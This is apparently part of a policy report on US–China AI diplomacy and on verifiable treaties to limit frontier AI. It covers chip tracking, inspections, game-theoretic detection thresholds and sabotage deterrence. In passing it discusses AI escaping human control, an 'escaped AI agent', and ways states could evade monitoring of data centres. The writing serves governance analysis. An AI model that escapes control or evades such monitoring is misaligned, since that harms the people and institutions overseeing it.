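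He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if the rules would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). KJZZ links the change of tone to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos had prompted a similar change of tone earlier in the year.

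#### The understanding on military AI

Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

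Bessent's two points differ greatly in practice. If the understanding covers only major actions, it resembles the nuclear statement. Governments take days or weeks to decide on a large operation, so requiring a person to approve it adds almost no delay. If it covers any military decision, it would include a gun that shoots down drones by itself, and the objection that human approval is too slow in combat would fully apply. The US military was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command at the time, and an analyst quoted by VOA said China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Neither government is likely to have meant to accept the broader version.

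Neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This may not matter much for the narrow version, which both can expect to follow anyway, but it would matter a great deal for the broad one.

Bessent denied that the understanding conflicted with the race, which he called a "very different" matter. "We must stay ahead," he said. He argued that American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and that any AI-based attack came from such models. The last claim is wrong, because Anthropic had reported in September that people were using its model, Claude, for cyber operations. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who thought that Washington wanted to manage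 risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, much as Bessent had said.

#### The next round

The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

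A shared requirement would go further than exchanging test methods because it could delay a release. But it could delay both sides equally. China already reviews generative AI before its public release, so the United States, whose reviews were still officially voluntary, would have to change its policy more.

For China, by contrast, it was very important to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also apply pressure, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce ran out on 10 January.

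### What the leader and the follower want

When Trump said that a leader shouldn't "open it up", he was objecting to sharing information. The side that is ahead usually knows more, so an equal exchange of technical knowledge helps the other side more. Even exchanging safety tests carries some risk, because a good test for dangerous abilities shows a developer which abilities to aim for. These are good reasons to be careful about what to share, but they don't apply to a limit that freezes the race and lets each side keep its methods to itself.

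A freeze, in which both sides stop where they are, should suit the leader and draw objections from the follower, because it makes the lead permanent. China makes this objection about nuclear weapons. An expert quoted in *Global Times* after the Shenzhen meeting called three-way arms negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" because China's arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

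So a leading country that turns down a freeze needs a reason besides its lead. It might expect the lead to grow, want the profits from better AI, doubt that its rival would comply, or think the danger is small. Trump has made statements that fit several of these reasons.

The earlier worked example can show how expectations block an agreement. First place is worth 10 and second place 2. Suppose a freeze would leave the leader with an 80 per cent chance of eventually coming first, while a race would impose an expected loss of d on both sides. The freeze is then worth 8.4 to the leader and 3.6 to the follower. If both sides expected the leader to have the same 80 per cent chance in a race, both would prefer the freeze, however small the expected loss.

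But if the follower thinks it would catch up with the leader in a race, it expects 6 − d from racing and will accept the freeze only if d is above 2.4. If the leader, meanwhile, thinks it would extend its lead and win 95 per cent of the time, it expects 9.6 − d and will accept only if d is above 1.2. The two governments could easily hold these forecasts at the same time, even though they can't both be right.

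The leader could make the freeze more attractive to the follower, for example by easing chip controls. If that reduced the leader's chance of coming first to 65 per cent, the follower would accept at any danger above 1.2, but the leader would now need a danger above 2.4. Any concession that lowers one side's threshold raises the other's by the same amount, because the two always add up to 3.6. That total is the prize gap of 8 multiplied by 0.45, since the two sides' estimates of their own chances of coming first add up to 145 per cent. A deal is therefore possible only if their estimates of the danger add up to more than 3.6.

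The two governments could narrow their remaining differences if they saw more danger in AI, expected less benefit from being first, or agreed on which country is catching up with the other. They disagreed widely on the last point in late 2026. Trump believed the United States led by a year or more, while Ma told *Global Times* that the United States could not constrain Chinese progress. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, might bring these estimates closer, but each government would have to let the other learn how good its best models are.

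## Agreements designed for states that do not trust each other

Two governments that won't show each other their best models can still agree to limit AI if each can tell whether the other is complying or can deter it from cheating. Researchers have proposed several such agreements, each designed to change at least one of the five premises that lead from a first-mover belief to rejecting a limit. Most target the last premise, that the rival will not accept the same limit. Others are meant to make being first less valuable or harder to achieve.

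### Treaties that wait for rivals to join

A country can sign a treaty that takes effect only after named rivals have joined, so it never has to hold back alone. This would answer Guthrie's objection to Casar's pause. But any country on the list can block the treaty by staying out. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. It has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

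An AI treaty could start with only the United States and China, but they would have to bring in the rest of the world soon afterwards. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they think somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

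*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is conditional in another sense. Government safety institutes would audit every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and countries would have to halt work on any model the institutes found unacceptably risky. The treaty addresses the premise that limits slow development, because it would cause long delays only when there was evidence of danger. But that evidence may be poor, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Secrecy might also keep the American and Chinese institutes from closely examining models from the other country, so they would have to accept each other's findings.

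A reciprocal limit has to end if the rival stops keeping it, so a treaty also needs terms for leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice before leaving a limit on compute, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A country outside the treaty could become a serious competitor that quickly, and the members would need to be free to respond. Scher and colleagues prefer 12 months, so that the other members have time to make sure the departing country won't be able to develop dangerous AI. If a country with a lead of about seven months found its rival cheating and waited out the notice period, it might lose four months of its lead under Finke's rule and all of it under the 12-month rule.

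### A complete draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty of 15 articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that building superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. Their treaty would therefore stop the race, possibly for decades. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations performed, and chips by comparison with Nvidia's H100.

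| Subject | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose (Article I) | Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence" |
| Decisions (Article III) | A council of the United States and China decides by consensus and can admit other members |
| Training (Article IV) | No new model may use more than 10²⁴ operations; above 10²², American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
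| Chips (Article V) | Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Research (Article VIII) | No research that would bring superintelligence closer or help developers evade monitoring; work on specific uses such as medicine may continue |
| Inspections (Article X) | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |
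| Enforcement (Article XII) | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Leaving (Article XV) | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of the country's large chip clusters |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could hardly train a forbidden model. The upper limit of 10²⁴ is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many operations to train a model it released in late 2024.

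Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better algorithms would soon make these numbers useless. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it would be 27 times smaller after three years, and a job that once took 16 chips two years would take the same chips about four weeks.

Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. The lowest figure comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

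MIRI's draft treaty would slow AI development and is meant to slow both sides equally. But the leading country loses more from an equal halt, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A government would sign only if it thought the danger from AI outweighed that loss. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough at the time of writing.

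The draft's inspection rules also have a flaw. The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, and its only members at first are China and the United States, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. In 1946 Baruch tried to remove a veto over punishments because he feared this kind of obstruction. The draft partly makes up for the flaw by letting both countries use satellites and spies, and by offering asylum to people who report violations. A veto would also look like an admission of guilt, though a government that had already decided to cheat might accept being suspected to avoid being caught.

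### Starting with small steps

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they describe a path of six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other confidentially about their most important systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only in the third stage, and the full treaty would come in the fourth. In the last two stages, the world would work on making superintelligence safe and eventually build it.

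The early stages barely slow development, so a government can accept them even if it believes the race is close. They also give each side a chance to learn whether the other keeps its word. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is one of these early measures.

But keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a government will keep a difficult one. China could be willing to report an escaped AI agent and still refuse to stop training frontier models. Introducing an agreement in stages also takes time, and there may be little of it if the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right. Scher and colleagues add that registering chips in stages, starting with the largest data centres, would give owners of smaller ones time to hide their chips.

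### Checking chips and data centres

The easiest way to check a limit on AI is to track chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

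Existing chips are harder to track. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into the chips. Scher and colleagues think secure built-in devices could take another two to five years to develop.

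Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for customers but not train them. A company could also declare what its chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to check the results.

This approach was less convincing by the end of 2026 than in 2025. Scher and colleagues assumed that running existing models would do little to advance AI research, and warned that checking would become harder, perhaps impossible, once that changed. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research, so a data centre running only permitted models could still be used for forbidden research, and slow cables wouldn't prevent that. Inspectors would have to look at the work the models were doing, which companies and armies would be much less willing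 to show them.

Inspections can also leak secrets, and the leading state has more to lose. MIRI's draft lets inspectors see training code and data but forbids them from taking any of it away. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a facility and report only whether it complied. Both governments would then have to trust the AI inspector.

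### How good the checks must be

The earlier worked example can show how reliable the checks have to be. Keep first place at 10 and second place at 2, and let the danger, d, be 2. Each state expects 6 if both keep the limit and 4 if both race. A state that secretly accelerates expects 6.8. Suppose that a rival that detects the cheating starts to race too. If the chance of detection is p, a cheat expects

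6.8 × (1 − p) + 4 × p = 6.8 − 2.8p

A state no longer gains from cheating once this falls below 6, which happens when p is above about 29 per cent. Inspectors who caught only one secret project in three would therefore be enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

If first place is worth 30, each state expects 16 when both keep the limit, 22.8 from undetected cheating and 14 from an open race. The chance of detection now has to be about 77 per cent. Verification must be much better because the first-mover belief is stronger, even though the technology is no more dangerous and the inspectors are no worse.

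How thorough inspections must be depends on how much the inspected government believes it would gain by being first. If American leaders think the winner takes everything, while Chinese leaders hold only the mild first-mover belief that their published plans suggest, China needs to inspect the United States more intrusively than the United States needs to inspect China. American officials, however, usually worry about Chinese cheating.

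Detection also has to come early. Suppose that when its rival finds out, the cheating state is far enough ahead to keep a 65 per cent chance of winning. If first place is worth 10, the chance of detection must then be at least 50 per cent to deter cheating. If first place is worth 30, even certain detection would not deter it, because the cheating state's expected payoff would be 18.2, compared with 16 for an honest state. If AI research accelerates, a few months of cheating will produce a larger lead, and inspectors will have less time to detect the cheating.

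### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

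Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

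The ban did little to deter the Soviet Union because detection was unlikely and had few consequences. American officials publicly voiced suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the United States stayed in the treaty and didn't resume making germ weapons. In the worked example, a state caught cheating loses its advantage, but the Soviet Union lost nothing even under strong suspicion.

The United States could accept the risk of responding this way. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Soviet Union gained a terrible weapon, but it didn't become dominant. A government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance can't accept the same risk from a secret AI project, so the Soviet case supports that government's demand for inspections.

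The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, partly because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. AI presents a similar difficulty, since a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers or train a forbidden model. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

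### Trade for certified countries

A treaty can also reward members with trade. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether countries enforce AI safety standards. To qualify, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Similarly, MIRI's draft normally allows members to buy AI chips from each other and normally forbids sales to outsiders.

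These rules penalize countries that refuse the limit, which gives a reluctant rival a reason to accept it. They are also meant to keep a rival that refuses from staying close in the race, since a country without chips should fall behind. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that trade and finance treaties work better than other treaties if they include enforcement mechanisms.

Trade restrictions would work best on countries that need American or Chinese technology. They would put less pressure on the United States and China, which have large markets of their own. In the worked example, a trade penalty worth 1 lowers the required chance of detection from 29 to 21 per cent if first place is worth 10, and from 77 to 69 per cent if it is worth 30. The threat of losing exports will not deter a government that expects an enormous prize for coming first.

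Washington would also have to promise to sell chips to China if it earned a certificate. Safer behaviour doesn't exempt China from American chip controls, so without that promise a certificate wouldn't change its incentives. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that came closer to this idea, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would have halted the construction of American data centres until Congress passed a safety law, and restricted chip exports to countries without comparable protections. This would have tied chip sales to a country's laws, but not to proof that it enforced them.

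### Making second place worth more

Sharing the benefits of AI reduces the prize gap. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Claire Dennis and others on sharing AI resources and technology with countries behind the frontier. Such sharing could persuade those countries to join a treaty, and might also suit a leading country that wanted more customers abroad.

Sharing the gains from the race could partly replace verification between rivals. Suppose that first place is worth 30 and second place 2, but the winner must give the loser 10. The places are then worth 20 and 12, so the gap between them falls from 28 to 8. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 77 per cent back to 29 per cent, so the two governments could accept far less intrusive inspections.

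The difficulty is getting the winner to keep its promise to share. If superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can force the winner to share, so the loser will put little value on the promise. The promise is most believable when the winner's advantage is modest, but then there is less need for it. To make it credible, the countries would have to hand over something in advance, such as chips or a share in the companies. A leading country that thinks like Trump, who rejected opening up to China because America was ahead, would object immediately, since the country behind could use the chips to catch up.

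### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to discourage a race for dominance without waiting for a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang had bought the advertisement urging Trump to win the "AI War" only weeks before this proposal. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival came close to dominance, because the alternatives are subjugation or an AI that has escaped control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive.

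Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly drastic actions. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre or its power plant, first by hacking and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary, but argue that nobody can protect a large data centre from them. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

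The threat of sabotage is meant to shrink the expected prize, since a state gains little from a project that its rivals will wreck before it is finished. It could also make verification less important. In the worked example, suppose a rival that detects cheating can ruin the cheat's project and leave the cheat in second place, worth 2. A 33 per cent chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating, even if first place is worth 30. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the sabotage starts a war.

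*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat alone might make countries police themselves, but only if their leaders know about it and believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that there may always be someone who doesn't. They also expect this kind of deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let states build dangerous systems in smaller projects that are harder to find. They acknowledge that a race also carries a risk of escalation, and that deterrence could leave more time for safety research.

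A state also needs to know what will provoke an attack. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for AI would work. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. If the red line is a test score, rivals can check it, but a developer can stay below it and still build something dangerous. A red line at "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but two governments could argue for months about whether a project had reached it.

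Deterrence also requires a promise of restraint, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make such a promise credible by building valuable systems that would automatically degrade if it broke the promise. However, the United States could secretly train new systems without this mechanism. The paper finds that narrow promises are easier to check. For example, a weapon that must stay inside a certain area only needs to detect its location, while one that must never strike first needs to determine who started the fighting.

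Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a treaty without verification as "toothless", but their own plan needs some cooperation. They want rivals to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. MIRI's treaty ultimately relies on force. A member could attack a project on credible evidence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack.

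### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill would also halt work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and begun to review models, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Sanders' office. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

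The bill's ban and pause would bind only the United States. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the ban and pause would apply whether or not those efforts succeeded. In the worked example with d at 2, a state that stops while its rival races expects 2, and it would expect 4 if it raced too. Stopping alone is the better choice only when d is above 12. Sanders and Casar may well believe the danger is that great, or that China would follow an American example, but a legislator who believes neither has a reason to vote against the bill.

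The new agency could check compliance inside the United States, since it would monitor frontier systems at every stage of development. The definition of superintelligence might cause trouble because it covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that this describes models already on sale in 2026. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI able to destroy humanity, and relies on limits on computation that inspectors can measure.

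The bill gives China no way to check that American companies have stopped, though the agency's records could later help with verification. Congress could make the pause reciprocal by letting it continue only while the president certified that China was keeping a similar one. That would address Guthrie's objection, but China could then end the American pause whenever it liked.

### The Manchester Compact

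Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads it in 2027. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter to him from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

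10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI, and bad actors should not get hold of it.

The compact could include both main rivals, the United States and China, because they belong to the G20. But the group's agreements are not legally binding, and its members decide by consensus. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027 but has admitted that the world can't wait that long to act. Trump has rejected international rules on AI. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in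 September, opens with what AI can do for productivity and competitiveness.

None of the four aims requires anyone to slow down, so a government that fears losing the race could accept them, much as Trump accepted audits in the White House Accord. Independent experts could check a company's safety practices. The British institute has offered to help, and it has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million a year. But China might not regard a close American ally as neutral.

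Checking companies that cooperate also does little to reveal a secret government project, which is what a distrustful rival fears most. The institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. If it used them to ask governments to declare their largest data centres, the compact would begin to address that fear without slowing anyone down.
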